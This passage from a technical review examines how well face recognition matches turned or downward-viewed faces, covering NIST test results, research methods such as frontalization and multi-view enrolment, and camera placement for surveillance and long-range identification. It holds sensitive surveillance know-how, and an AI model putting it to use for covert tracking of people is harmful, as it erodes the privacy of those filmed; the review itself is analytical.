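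Ranks don't show the size of such differences. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that ROC's lowest placing in March 2026 was 14th, at 45 degrees or more. In January 2026, an algorithm from the company Entrust placed 181st at 45 degrees or more and 178th on visa and border pairs overall, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026). Entrust's two placings are almost equal, but for an algorithm near the middle of the table, the error rate at 45 degrees could be several times the overall rate.

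Klare argues that dozens of suppliers are now so accurate that agencies can give more weight to cost, customer support and hardware. This is sensible for frontal photographs. For turned faces, a buyer who ignored accuracy could end up with many times the misses, so NIST's older advice to choose the most accurate algorithm, other things being equal, still fits better.

Accuracy depends as much on the version of an algorithm as on its supplier. Grother lists the continued use of an old algorithm as a risk, citing a developer whose FNMR fell from 28% to under 0.2%. Grother, Ngan and Watson identify the developer as Rank One Computing, now called ROC, and date the change to between 2017 and 2023. An agency still using the early version would gain little from its supplier's current ranking. Updating requires computing new embeddings for the whole gallery. NIST suggests that police could then reopen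 unsolved cases, since the new version may find matches that earlier searches missed.

NIST describes most of the algorithms it tests as prototypes from developers' laboratories, so a buyer should ask whether the product on sale uses the same algorithm that NIST tested. Paravision says that it submits production software and states which version each result belongs to. NIST also warns that real galleries contain photographs that no algorithm can match, such as files with no face in them, and says that users should add the share of such photographs to the published miss rates.

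NIST advises prospective users to consider whether face recognition can meet a formal written accuracy requirement. Such a requirement would have to state both the head angle and the false alarm rate. For example, in March 2023, with a gallery of 1.6 million, the same Neurotechnology algorithm had a miss rate of 0.10% for frontal probes at rank 1 and 16.00% for profiles with a threshold.

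## What can be done to recognise turned faces better?

NIST measures how well commercial algorithms handle turned heads, but developers keep their methods secret, so the evidence about what helps comes from published research. Researchers have tried changing the training photographs, the probe and its embedding. Operators can also enrol more views of each person, or search only frames where people face the camera. On the usual tests, methods that change the network or the images raise scores by about one percentage point or less, and turning the face in the probe to the front often makes matching worse.

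### Adding turned faces to the training photographs

Profile photographs are rare in training collections, so the obvious remedy is to add more. Collecting real ones is slow because the network needs both frontal and turned photographs of many thousands of people. Mesec and Jović instead made profiles from frontal photographs, a method they call defrontalization.

They first trained an image generator on pairs of real photographs, one frontal and one in profile, from a private collection covering about 50,000 people. The generator takes the left or right half of a frontal face and produces a profile from that side, so one photograph can yield two profiles. They then trained a 50-layer ArcFace network from scratch on 5.8 million photographs, after turning about 20% of them into profiles. They chose these from the most frontal photographs, on which the generator works best. The generator is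 used only in training, so recognition is as fast as before.

Training a network with generated profiles raised its rank-1 accuracy on Multi-PIE from 70.0% to 78.6% at 90 degrees and from 95.6% to 97.0% at 75 degrees, compared with the same network trained without them. On CFP-FP the gain was only 0.2 percentage points, less than the difference between two plain networks trained in almost the same way. Accuracy on LFW, where most faces are nearly frontal, fell by one pair in 6,000.

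The generated profiles are partly guesswork, since a frontal photograph gives only indirect evidence of how far the nose projects. Mesec and Jović also found that the generator reproduced lighting poorly. A wrong nose does little harm in one of millions of training pictures, but in a probe it could lead to a match with the wrong person.

Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, generated faces of people who do not exist, partly to avoid the privacy problems of using photographs from the web. Their generator converts a random embedding into a face, and the positions of five landmarks set the direction of the head. They made 50 images of each of 10,000 invented people. A network trained on mostly frontal versions classified 82.2% of CFP-FP pairs correctly, and including profiles raised this to 93.2%. Accuracy on LFW also rose, from 98.7% to 99.2%. However,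 training on about the same number of real photographs, from CASIA-WebFace, gave 96.9% on CFP-FP, while training on 12 million synthetic images gave 94.8%.

It is hard to vary the head angle in training images without changing who the person appears to be. HSFace10K, an earlier dataset from the same group, had the widest range of yaw of the six that Wu and colleagues compared, and CASIA-WebFace had the second narrowest. Yet a network trained on HSFace10K scored 89.0% on CFP-FP, almost eight points below one trained on CASIA-WebFace. At large angles, some HSFace10K images looked like somebody else, so the network learned to treat different faces as one person.

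The newer generator reduces this drift, but other faults remain. Only one of the synthetic training sets produced a network that told identical twins apart better than guessing, and it scored 50.15%. A network trained on 4 million real photographs scored 64.2%. Accuracy also varied more between demographic groups when networks were trained on synthetic faces.

### Turning the probe to face the camera

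Frontalization uses a generator to produce a frontal picture from the turned probe. The system then matches that picture against the gallery in the usual way. The advantage is that the operator can keep the existing network and gallery.

The generator fills in the part of the face that was hidden from the camera. It can mirror the visible half, but then a mole on one cheek appears on both, and any real difference between the two sides disappears. A full profile also doesn't directly show the width of the face or the distance between the eyes. The generator estimates these from patterns in its training photographs, so the result can look convincing even when the cheeks or eye spacing are wrong. The recognition network then computes an embedding from the whole picture, without separating the real parts from the generated ones.

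An early example shows how much identity this can lose. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Large-Pose Face Frontalization in the Wild*, estimated the three-dimensional shape of the head and used it to guide the generator. They also trained the generator to produce faces that a recognition network would assign to the right person. Rank-1 accuracy on Multi-PIE, in per cent, was:

| Yaw | Original probe | Generated frontal picture | Both combined |
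|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 95.6 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| 30° | 92.6 | 82.0 | 92.5 |
| 60° | 84.3 | 70.8 | 85.2 |
| 90° | 58.2 | 46.2 | 61.2 |

The generated pictures did worse than the originals at every angle. Combining the two helped by 3 points in full profile, but by at most 0.1 points at 45 degrees or less. Without the recognition network to guide the training, the average accuracy of the generated pictures fell from 74.2% to 59.2%.

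Later generators did much better on Multi-PIE, but the gains may not carry over to other photographs. One of them, FFWM, reached 93% on profile faces in Multi-PIE, but when Mesec and Jović applied it to the photographs in CFP-FP, the accuracy of their plain network fell from 97.9% to 85.2%. Accuracy also fell on LFW, from 99.8% to 99.5%, and the time per face rose from 5 to 11 milliseconds.

Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, tested two more generators on photographs from CASIA-WebFace. For each source photograph, they built a lineup from another picture of the same person and the five most similar pictures in the collection. They used the generators to turn the lineup faces to the front and left the source photograph unchanged. ArcFace picked the right person in 89.5% of the original lineups. This fell to 80.4% with CFR-GAN, which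 redraws the flat picture, and to 43.4% with NextFace, which builds a three-dimensional model of the face. CFR-GAN blurred the skin and made faces more alike, while NextFace sometimes warped them. Part of the loss has little to do with turned heads, because they altered every lineup picture, including those that were already frontal.

They had more success when they treated only the lineups likely to fail. After adding CodeFormer, a program that restores detail in faces, they report an accuracy of 92.8% with a classifier choosing which lineups to treat. That figure seems to assume that the classifier makes no mistakes. The treatment corrected 31.9% of the lineups that ArcFace had failed, which were 10.5% of the total. Correcting that many without spoiling any successes would raise accuracy from 89.5% to about 92.8%. When they tested the actual classifier on 48,965 samples, the treatment corrected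 221 failures and spoiled 31 successes, a net gain of 0.4 percentage points.

Norman and Farid warn agencies against applying such tools to every image. They also say that any forensic use should come with a record of the software, its settings and when it was applied.

### Correcting the embedding

A developer can also correct the embedding of a turned face, which avoids drawing a picture at all. The method that Stanishev and colleagues propose takes the embedding f and an estimate of the head's pose, and computes

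corrected embedding = f + T₁(f) ⊙ P₁(pose) + T₂(f) ⊙ P₂(pose).

T₁ and T₂ are small networks that calculate corrections from the embedding. P₁ and P₂ convert the estimated pose into weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The weights let the system apply a large correction to a profile and a small one to a nearly frontal face.

Stanishev and colleagues trained the whole system on 5.1 million real photographs and about 530,000 simulated pictures of turned faces. They then kept the part that computes f unchanged and trained the correction further on pairs that matched a real frontal photograph with a simulated view of the same person turned by 40 to 90 degrees. This brought the corrected embedding of the turned view closer to the embedding of the frontal one.

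In the simplified example from earlier, with a = 0.7, the frontal embedding is (0.7, 0.71, 0) and the profile is (0.7, 0, 0.71), which gives a similarity score of 0.49. Adding a correction of (0, 0.5, −0.5) to the profile raises the score to 0.96. But the network has to predict the part of the frontal embedding that the profile lacks, and this part differs from person to person. If the network predicts nearly the same values for everyone, a profile will also score higher against strangers' frontal photographs.

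On its own, adding the simulated pictures to the training set raised accuracy on CPLFW from 92.75% to 93.37%, more than half of the full method's gain. On CFP-FP, the simulated pictures contributed only 0.05 of the 0.24 points gained. Accuracy on LFW rose slightly, from 99.75% to 99.83%, so recognition of frontal faces did not get worse. However, the method needs a reasonable estimate of the pose, and an agency that adopted it would have to compute new embeddings for its whole gallery.

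### Turning the frontal photograph instead

Turning a profile photograph to the front means inventing the hidden half of the face, so it may be safer to turn the frontal photograph to the side. *Test-Time Augmentation for Pose-invariant Face Recognition* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2025) describes a method called Pose-TTA that does this when the system compares two photographs, without retraining the network.

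Pose-TTA first estimates the yaw of both faces and selects the more frontal one. If the two faces point in opposite directions, it mirrors the selected photograph. LivePortrait, a program that animates portraits, then turns that face to match the pose of the other. The face recognition network computes embeddings for the original photograph, the turned version and the mirror images of both. Pose-TTA averages these four embeddings, giving real images a weight of 0.75 and generated ones 0.25. For the other photograph, it averages the embeddings of the original and its mirror image. The final score is the cosine similarity of the two averages.

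Across 14 networks, Pose-TTA raised accuracy by an average of 0.72 percentage points on CPLFW and 0.19 on CFP-FP. Accuracy on LFW and two tests of ageing barely changed. In a direct comparison on an 18-layer network, it raised CFP-FP accuracy from 94.81% to 95.34%, while generating frontal views lowered it to 94.41%. Pose-TTA still relied mainly on the real photographs. When Jung and colleagues gave the generated views all the weight, CFP-FP accuracy fell to 90.07%. They chose the weight of 0.75 on the same tests they report, which may slightly inflate the results.

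Animation can also transfer one person's features to another. When LivePortrait copied the other person's expression as well as their pose, the shapes of the eyes, mouth and face shifted towards that person's. Jung and colleagues therefore copied only the pose. Any remaining shift would be most harmful when the two photographs show different people, because it would make them look more alike.

Pose-TTA suits one-to-one comparisons better than searches. To search a gallery of a million frontal photographs, the system would have to turn every one to the angle of each new probe. An operator could instead generate a few standard angles in advance, or turn only the photographs on a shortlist. A shortlist would avoid most of the computation, but Pose-TTA could not recover the matching photograph if it wasn't on the list.

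### Enrolling several views

An agency can store real photographs of each person from several angles instead of using generated images. The gallery is then more likely to include a photograph taken from about the same angle as a probe image of a turned face.

The system needs a rule for combining the views. It can compare the probe with every stored view and keep each person's highest score (the best-score rule). Or it can average each person's embeddings at enrolment, rescale the average to length 1 and compare the probe with that.

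The simplified example shows that averaging embeddings raises the scores of turned faces but lowers those of frontal ones. The profile probe scores 0.49 when the gallery holds only the frontal embedding and 0.86 when it holds the average. A frontal probe also scores 0.86 against the average, down from 1 against the frontal embedding. If the gallery holds both views separately and the best score is used, the profile probe scores 1, because in this example it has the same embedding as the stored profile.

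The best-score rule leaves the correct frontal match intact but gives every stranger more chances to match. If each of N people has K stored views, and all comparisons are independent and have the same false match rate, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^(N × K).

With 10,000 people enrolled and a false match rate of one in a million, the false alarm rate is 1.0% with one view of each person, 3.0% with three and 26% with 30. The true increase is probably smaller, because photographs of one person resemble each other and tend to produce false matches with the same strangers. But profiles may produce more false matches per comparison, since two strangers can score higher just because they face the same way.

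Extra photographs can also help to detect false matches. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a classifier that uses the ranks of the top-ranked person's other photographs in the search results. These should also be high if the probe shows that person, but the photographs may be scattered further down if it shows a lookalike. The classifier worked only with networks trained using newer methods of the ArcFace type. It may be less reliable for a profile probe, because the correct person's frontal photographs could also rank low.

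Photographs from a few well-chosen angles may be enough. Ung and colleagues used the best-score rule to search for 67 people whose probes covered the full range of yaw, with pitch up to 30 degrees either way. The network identified 81% of probes using photographs at nine yaw angles, from 45 degrees on one side to 45 on the other, and 82% using only three, one frontal and one at 45 degrees to each side. Replacing one side view with a mirrored copy of the other gave 78% or 81%, depending on the side. These differences amount to at most three people. But they did not test a gallery with a single frontal photograph under the same conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the side views add.

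Huang and Xiang propose gathering the extra views automatically. Whenever a probe matches someone with a score of at least 0.5, their system stores the probe's embedding under that person's name, unless it is almost identical to one already there. The system keeps up to 30 of these, discarding the oldest first but never the original enrolment. They report that four stored samples raised rank-1 accuracy from 71.2% to 94.5% at 45 degrees and from 91.2% to 91.8% for frontal faces. These figures are a weak guide to real faces because the yaw was simulated. The starting accuracy at 45 degrees was also only 59% in another of their experiments.

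The method helps only if the same people return, as commuters do to a traffic camera. It also risks making errors permanent. If a stranger matches by mistake, the system stores the stranger's face under the enrolled person's name, and the stranger's next photograph will match that name more easily.

Enrolling more photographs of each person can help even when most are frontal. In NIST's 2018 tests, one algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.31% of searches when only each person's latest police photograph was enrolled. Enrolling all of their police photographs cut this to 0.14%.

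Embeddings take up little space. At four bytes per number, a 512-number embedding takes about two kilobytes, so three views of 12 million people would fill about 74 gigabytes. Searching them takes more computing, which is why NIST (2021) suspended its tests of galleries with several photographs per person. Taking the extra photographs is probably the largest expense, since passport offices collect only a frontal view. Police forces that already take side views could start with those.

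### Rejecting turned frames

The simplest measure is to search only images in which the face is close to frontal. Software estimates the yaw and pitch of each face, and the system rejects any face beyond a set limit. Alternatively, the system can use a face image quality score, a single estimate of how likely an image is to match correctly. Pose affects this score, as do blur, lighting and covered features.

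When a passport office or border gate rejects an image, another attempt usually follows. Grother (2021) describes systems that repeat the capture until the quality is high enough, or keep the best image after a fixed number of attempts. When a camera records a sequence of images, the system can search with the best one and discard the rest. Both approaches help only if the person faces the camera at some point.

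If no better image arrives, rejecting the turned one improves the reported accuracy without helping the system recognise more people. In an example from NIST, a system compares eight people with their own photographs and fails to match three, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 37.5%. Discarding the three probe images with the lowest quality scores removes two failures and one success. One of the remaining five comparisons fails, so the FNMR falls to 20%, but the system now recognises four people instead of five.

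If c is the share of people whose image passes the filter and m is the miss rate among them, the share of all enrolled people that the system fails to find is

1 − c(1 − m).

In NIST's example, c is 5/8 and m is 1/5, so the system fails to find half of the people. A supplier that reported only m would give a miss rate of 20%. To judge a filtered system, a buyer therefore needs to know how many faces it rejected.

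Filtering by angle reduces false alarms because it reduces the number of searches, and it lets the operator avoid searching at angles where the algorithm performs badly. But the angle limit should suit the algorithm. The commercial product that Schulz and colleagues tested performed far better on views from the side than from below, so a limit of 15 degrees in every direction would discard many sideways views that it could match.

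Wayman (2021) explains that the US Office of Biometric Identity Management compares faces for other organisations but doesn't take the photographs and generally can't discard any. It wants to use quality scores to give better images more weight when combining several of the same person. This keeps everyone searchable, but it doesn't help when the only image of someone is poor.

Filters can also make mistakes. NIST tests whether software can detect specific defects in a photograph, including a turned head, and Yang (2023) reports that NIST has added photographs whose yaw and pitch were determined by hand. NIST found that all the programs had some success at measuring quality. It also ranks programs' overall quality scores in its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* reported in September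 2025 that these programs were getting better at predicting failed matches, but only gradually, and that some of the best were several years old.

### Larger networks and training sets

Jung and colleagues also report results for networks of different sizes and with different training sets, which help readers judge how large the gains from special methods are by comparison. The table shows the percentage of pairs classified correctly before and after each change. CPLFW and CFP-FP test turned faces, while LFW shows whether accuracy on mostly frontal faces fell.

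| Change | CPLFW | CFP-FP | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defrontalized training images (Mesec and Jović) | 92.7 → 93.0 | 97.9 → 98.1 | 99.8 → 99.8 |
| Frontalized test images (Mesec and Jović) | – | 97.9 → 85.2 | 99.8 → 99.5 |
| Simulated training images and corrected embeddings (Stanishev and colleagues) | 92.8 → 93.8 | 98.4 → 98.7 | 99.8 → 99.8 |
| Pose-TTA on a 50-layer network (Jung and colleagues) | 94.2 → 94.8 | 99.0 → 98.9 | 99.8 → 99.8 |
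| From 18 to 101 layers, with 4.2 million training images (Jung and colleagues) | 92.3 → 94.6 | 97.8 → 99.3 | 99.6 → 99.8 |
| From 0.49 to 4.2 million training images, with 101 layers (Jung and colleagues) | 90.1 → 94.6 | 97.4 → 99.3 | 99.3 → 99.8 |
| From 4.2 to 12 million training images, with 101 layers (Jung and colleagues) | 94.6 → 94.6 | 99.3 → 99.2 | 99.8 → 99.8 |

Increasing the training set from half a million to 4.2 million images almost halved the errors on CPLFW, a far larger gain than any of the special methods produced. Tripling the number of images from there made no difference. The choice of images also matters. A 101-layer network trained on the 4.2 million images in the WebFace4M collection scored 94.6% on CPLFW, while one trained on 5.8 million images from an older collection scored 93.5%.

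A plain 50-layer network trained on WebFace4M also scored higher on both tests of turned faces than Stanishev and colleagues' full method, which used a network of the same depth. The comparison isn't exact, because Jung and colleagues averaged each image's embedding with that of its mirror image. Even so, a developer with a small or old training set would probably do better to replace it before trying special methods. Those methods can still help afterwards. Pose-TTA added 0.83 points on CPLFW with the network trained on 12 million images, but nothing on CFP-FP.

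CPLFW and CFP-FP use much looser thresholds than a watchlist. A network could classify 99% of pairs correctly while accepting 1% of strangers, a false match rate 10,000 times higher than one in a million. Small gains on these tests may therefore disappear at the threshold a watchlist needs. The risk is greatest for methods that generate faces or predict missing features, because these can raise the scores of strangers as well as those of the right person.

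## How well does matching work on surveillance video?

People may not face a surveillance camera, but it usually records each of them many times as they walk past. In footage of a travel concourse, the best algorithm that NIST tested in 2015 missed 35% of the people it should have found in a gallery of 48,000. The best one in 2024 missed 5% in the same footage. Miss rates are still much higher when the cameras are far away, high up or on drones, and ranged from 32% to 66% in one recent comparison of four systems. Faces in that footage are often small and blurred as well as seen from a steep angle, so it is hard to tell how much each problem adds to the miss rate.

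### Height, distance and pixels

Take a camera at a height h above someone's head and a horizontal distance d away. If the person's head is level, the camera sees the face at a pitch of φ from a straight-line distance of r, where

tan φ = h / d, r = √(h² + d²).

A camera 2 metres above head height records a level face from 45 degrees above at a distance of 2 metres, and from about 11 degrees above at 10 metres. The angle improves with distance, but the face takes up fewer pixels. If the camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, eyes 6 cm apart and r metres away appear about 100 / r pixels apart near the middle of the picture.

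| Horizontal distance | Pitch | Pixels between the eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 45° | 35 |
| 4 m | 27° | 22 |
| 6 m | 18° | 16 |
| 10 m | 11° | 10 |
| 20 m | 6° | 5 |

*Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) reports its best results on video in which the eyes were typically 20 to 55 pixels apart. The passport standard it cites specifies 120 pixels. The camera in the table captures faces with at least 20 pixels between the eyes only within 5 metres in a straight line, where it sees a level face from at least 24 degrees above.

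Lowering the camera to 1 metre above head height would reduce that 24 degrees to 12. A longer lens also helps. With a 15-degree field of view, the eyes are 43 pixels apart at 10 metres, where the pitch is 11 degrees. But the picture then covers only 2.7 metres across at that distance, compared with almost 12 before, so it is wide enough for a doorway or a corridor but not for a station hall.

These angles assume a level head. If someone 10 metres away bows their head by 30 degrees to read a phone, the pitch is about 41 degrees.

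### Blur, light and obstruction

Motion blur tends to get worse as the camera looks down more steeply. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 cm during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. If they are walking towards the camera, they move 2.8 × sin φ cm across its line of sight, where φ is the camera's downward angle. At 11 degrees that is about half a centimetre, a tenth of the distance between the eyes. At 45 degrees it is 2 cm, a third of that distance. A longer lens magnifies the blur along with the face. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but needs more light.

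Indoor light usually comes from the ceiling and leaves shadows under the brow and nose. Bright doors or windows behind people can also make their faces too dark. Mounting a camera high gives a view over a crowd, but a hat brim hides more of the face from that angle. Grother and colleagues add that some people never look towards the camera, and that video compression removes facial detail.

### Using many frames of one person

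Someone who walks towards a camera at normal speed, from 10 metres away to 5, appears in about 90 frames at 25 frames per second. The software detects the faces in each frame and links those that seem to belong to one person into a track, for example because their positions in successive frames nearly coincide. The system can then search with the best face in the track or combine several.

Choosing the best face requires a way to rank faces. In experiments for *Quo Vadis RankList-based System in Face Recognition?* (2024), the software chose the face with the highest score from the face detector. That score measures the detector's confidence that it has found a face, which is not quite the same as how easily a network can identify the person. *TransFIRA+* (2026) describes a method that instead predicts how recognisable each frame will be to the particular network in use. The paper reports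 that modern networks can still recognise faces in many frames that look badly degraded, so picking the sharpest-looking frames may discard useful ones.

To combine frames, the system can average their embeddings, giving more weight to the better ones:

track embedding = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, rescaled to length 1.

Averaging across video frames partly cancels errors that vary from one frame to the next, such as image noise. It doesn't cancel the effect of a head that stays turned the same way, because that effect is present in every frame.

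The woman in the earlier worked example scores 0.78 when she faces the camera and 0.42 when she turns 60 degrees away, and the threshold is 0.50. If she faces the camera in one frame out of ten, searching with that frame triggers an alert, but averaging the ten scores gives 0.46, which is too low to trigger one. If she never faces the camera, her best score is 0.42 and the system misses her with either method.

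An ordinary tracker can also swap people's identities after they pass in front of one another, as a clip in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) shows. An embedding averaged over such a track would mix two faces. The paper's system adds a step that compares people's appearance and corrects the swap.

A tracker can also split one person's appearance into several tracks, and the system then searches for that person several times. In NIST's newer video test, described in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025), one successful track is enough for a person to count as found. Each person who is not enrolled counts as at most one false alarm, although an operator could get several alerts about the same stranger.

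### The Face in Video Evaluation of 2017

NIST's first large test on video used 36 algorithms that 16 companies submitted in December 2015, so its results describe the technology of that time. It was separate from the Prize Challenge. For six of the seven video sets, fixed cameras filmed people who were mostly unaware of the cameras, and the gallery held portraits of up to 48,000 people. The seventh set came from television journalism, and pose varied widely in both the video and the enrolled photographs.

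The table gives rank-1 miss rates, in per cent, for four of the more accurate developers. Each gallery held 480 people, except the journalism gallery, which held 935.

| Setting | NEC | Eyedea | 3M Cogent | Toshiba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate, webcam | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Aircraft loading bridge | 6 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Luggage rack, webcam | 12 | 24 | 25 | 32 |
| Sports arena | 14 | 23 | 39 | 44 |
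| First concourse | 15 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Second concourse | 13 | 10 | 16 | 28 |
| Television journalism | 42 | 49 | 60 | 53 |

Grother and colleagues consider the luggage-rack video to be typical of footage from banks and shops, where owners install cameras to record events rather than to recognise faces. The video combined steep angles with low resolution, so the miss rates for it don't show the effect of either one alone.

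Live surveillance also needs a threshold. On the first concourse, the threshold allowed ten false alarms in about 20 hours of video, in which NEC's algorithm detected more than 17,000 faces. At that threshold, the algorithm missed 20% of the enrolled people with a gallery of 480, 21% with 4,800 and 35% with 48,000. Without the threshold, its rank-1 miss rate was 16% with 4,800 people and 26% with 48,000. That is an increase of about 60% for a gallery ten times larger, whereas the growth rate that NIST later measured on police portraits implies an increase of about 15%. Gallery size seems to matter more when the probe images are poor, although the two tests used algorithms from different years.

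Grother and colleagues also changed one condition at a time. The miss rates below are in per cent, before and after each change.

| Change | NEC | Eyedea | 3M Cogent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera at 1.83 m instead of 2.44 m | 15 → 13 | 39 → 32 | 63 → 43 |
| People held up in a queue instead of walking freely | 17 → 9 | 46 → 27 | 53 → 23 |
| Sound and video to attract attention | 26 → 10 | 46 → 26 | 53 → 20 |
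| Three cameras combined instead of the ceiling camera alone | 26 → 16 | 46 → 38 | 53 → 41 |
| All appearances before one camera combined | 14 → 2 | 32 → 5 | 43 → 8 |
| Three enrolled views instead of one, top 10 candidates | 4 → 3 | 5 → 4 | 18 → 9 |

Comparing results with and without something to attract people's attention comes closest to isolating the effect of head angle. People walked freely in both conditions, and the main difference was where they looked. NEC's miss rate fell by more than half with the attraction, which suggests that pose caused most of its misses in that setting. Some people may also have slowed down, which would have reduced the blur. A live picture of the people walking worked less well as an attraction because they waved and pulled faces at it.

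The other useful comparison is between camera heights, because the difference was too small to affect resolution much. For someone 3 metres away with eyes 1.6 metres above the ground, raising the camera from 1.83 to 2.44 metres would increase the pitch from about 4 to 16 degrees but the straight-line distance by only about 4%. NEC's algorithm lost 2 percentage points and 3M Cogent's lost 20, so tolerance of even a moderate pitch depended heavily on the algorithm.

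Combining all of a person's appearances in front of one camera improved matching the most, because over a few hours most people faced that camera at some point. But the result may come too late to act on. A shop gains little from learning at closing time that a known thief came in that morning. The method is better suited to searching past recordings, such as when tracing an arriving passenger's route through an airport.

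The extra enrolled views showed the face turned 22 degrees to each side. They nearly halved the misses of 3M Cogent's algorithm but made little difference to the two algorithms that already handled turned faces well. Enrolling people from video, which shows each face from many angles, had a larger effect in the journalism set, where it cut NEC's miss rate from 42% to 6%.

Grother and colleagues conclude that recognition against frontal photographs essentially succeeds only when the camera has a clear view of a sufficiently frontal face. They conservatively estimate that an algorithm needs a face within 15 degrees of frontal for one second.

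### The same videos in 2024

NIST repeated the test in 2024 with 31 algorithms from 11 developers. Hom and colleagues compare the best results from the two tests on the same videos (miss rates in per cent, rounded):

| Setting | Gallery size | False alarms allowed | Best 2015 | Best 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Luggage rack | 4,800 | 1 | 45 | 0 |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24 | 3 |
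| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26 | 1 |
| Television journalism | 935 | 100 | 62 | 20 |

The luggage-rack result stands out because that footage has both a steep angle and low resolution. In 2015 the best algorithm missed almost half of the people in it, and by 2024 the best one missed almost nobody. The best software therefore now has little trouble with an ordinary indoor camera that looks down at people. Faces in television journalism are still difficult to match, even with fewer than a thousand people in the gallery. Hom and colleagues attribute this to large yaw angles and uncontrolled enrolment photographs.

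The table shows the best result in each setting, and these may come from different algorithms. The sports arena and concourse sets each covered about 50 people, so a few who were hard to recognise could account for most of the remaining misses.

Algorithms perform much better when people cooperate than they do in even the best concourse result. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, searched with photographs of travellers who had faced a camera as they left the United States. With 42,000 people in the gallery and false alarms in one of every 3,333 searches, the best algorithm missed 0.43% of the travellers.

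### Long range and raised cameras

The US intelligence research agency IARPA has paid for much of the recent work on harder footage. Its Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) programme began in November 2021 and was to last four years. According to IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025), the programme aims to identify people from more than 300 metres away and from watchtowers or drones at downward angles of 20 degrees or more. The systems can use body shape and gait (way of walking) as well as the face.

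Liu and colleagues built one of these systems, FarSight, and tested it on 424 people. The difficult videos came from up to 1,000 metres away and from up to 50 degrees above, with heads at least 20 pixels high. They searched two galleries of about 880 people each, with several images and videos per person. The table gives FarSight's miss rates in per cent:

| Features used | Outside the top 20 | With a threshold (1% false alarms) |
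|---|---|---|
| Face | 20.0 | 57.1 |
| Face, body shape and gait | 4.5 | 44.9 |

Even with all three features, FarSight would be far more useful to someone reviewing a list of candidates than to a watchlist operator. When the face was hidden or less than 20 pixels high, the face-only version missed 82.5% of people at the same false alarm rate.

NIST also tested FarSight on BRIAR footage in its 2024 face-only evaluation. Liu and colleagues report that FarSight missed 32% of people at a false alarm rate of 1%. Another BRIAR team missed 54%, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The galleries averaged 559 people, according to Hom and colleagues. These miss rates are several times higher than the 5% on the concourse, even though the concourse gallery was 86 times larger.

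FarSight had an advantage over commercial products because its developers trained it on BRIAR footage of other people. The developers say NIST's gallery included high-quality pictures resembling police portraits, which may be why FarSight's miss rate was lower in NIST's test than in their own. Liu and colleagues describe enrolling each person with one frontal photograph, whereas Hom and colleagues describe using a varying mixture of photographs and video.

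NIST's results on distance come from long-lens video of people who cooperated and weren't trying to look away. Hom and colleagues report that recognition was possible at 300 metres in a gallery of 48,000, even when turbulent air distorted the picture, but that accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. NIST's page, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), gave early 2025 as the latest date for a full public report, but it still linked to none in May 2026.

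Software that corrects for turbulence has helped only slightly so far. On an earlier version of the BRIAR test, Liu and colleagues reduced FarSight's face-only miss rate from 52.4% to 49.9% by restoring the video before the search.

### Separating angle from resolution

The BRIAR miss rates above don't show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from viewing angle, because the difficult videos mix footage from distant ground-level cameras, raised cameras and drones. *Quo Vadis RankList-based System in Face Recognition?* reports results by distance. At a threshold that accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people, a baseline network accepted 44.5% of same-person pairs at close range and 13.5% at the farthest range. But the test used only one frame from each video, and distance affects blur and turbulence as well as the size of the face.

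Aykac, Brogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios*, come closer to isolating the effect of camera angle. They compared cameras at eye level, 4 to 17 metres from the subject, with cameras 6 to 13 metres away that looked down at more than 12 degrees. They say the comparison illustrates how challenging raised cameras are. But the five systems they tested combined the face with body shape and gait, so the difference between the two groups of cameras doesn't measure face recognition alone.

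The effect of resolution is easier to isolate. In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 people outdoors from 100 metres away and compared the footage with frontal phone pictures. Two third-floor cameras, one with an optical zoom and one without, were 9 to 10 metres above the ground, so the pitch was only about 5 degrees. The eyes were about 55 pixels apart with the zoom and 4 without it.

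With the zoom and three enrolled pictures per person, four networks rejected only 0.5 to 1.5% of same-person pairs at thresholds meant to accept 1% of different-person pairs. Without the zoom, their error rate was 37 to 44% at the threshold where the two kinds of error were equally common, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The distance and height were the same with and without the zoom, so most of the difference must come from the resolution. The camera in the earlier table would also record the eyes only 4 pixels apart at 25 metres.

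The low-resolution results were better from the ground floor. The networks improved as the software combined more frames, and the best two accepted about 80% of same-person pairs with 40 frames and ten enrolled pictures. Komaty and colleagues present elevated viewpoints as a weakness of current networks. But a pitch of 5 degrees probably didn't cause the much worse results from the third floor, because 15 or even 30 degrees had little effect on otherwise frontal faces in other tests. Differences between the cameras or in the size of the faces seem more plausible causes.

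Komaty and colleagues made their collection partly because access to BRIAR and IJB-S, another collection of surveillance video, is highly restricted. Outside researchers therefore have difficulty checking published results on either one or reanalysing them by angle.

### Drones

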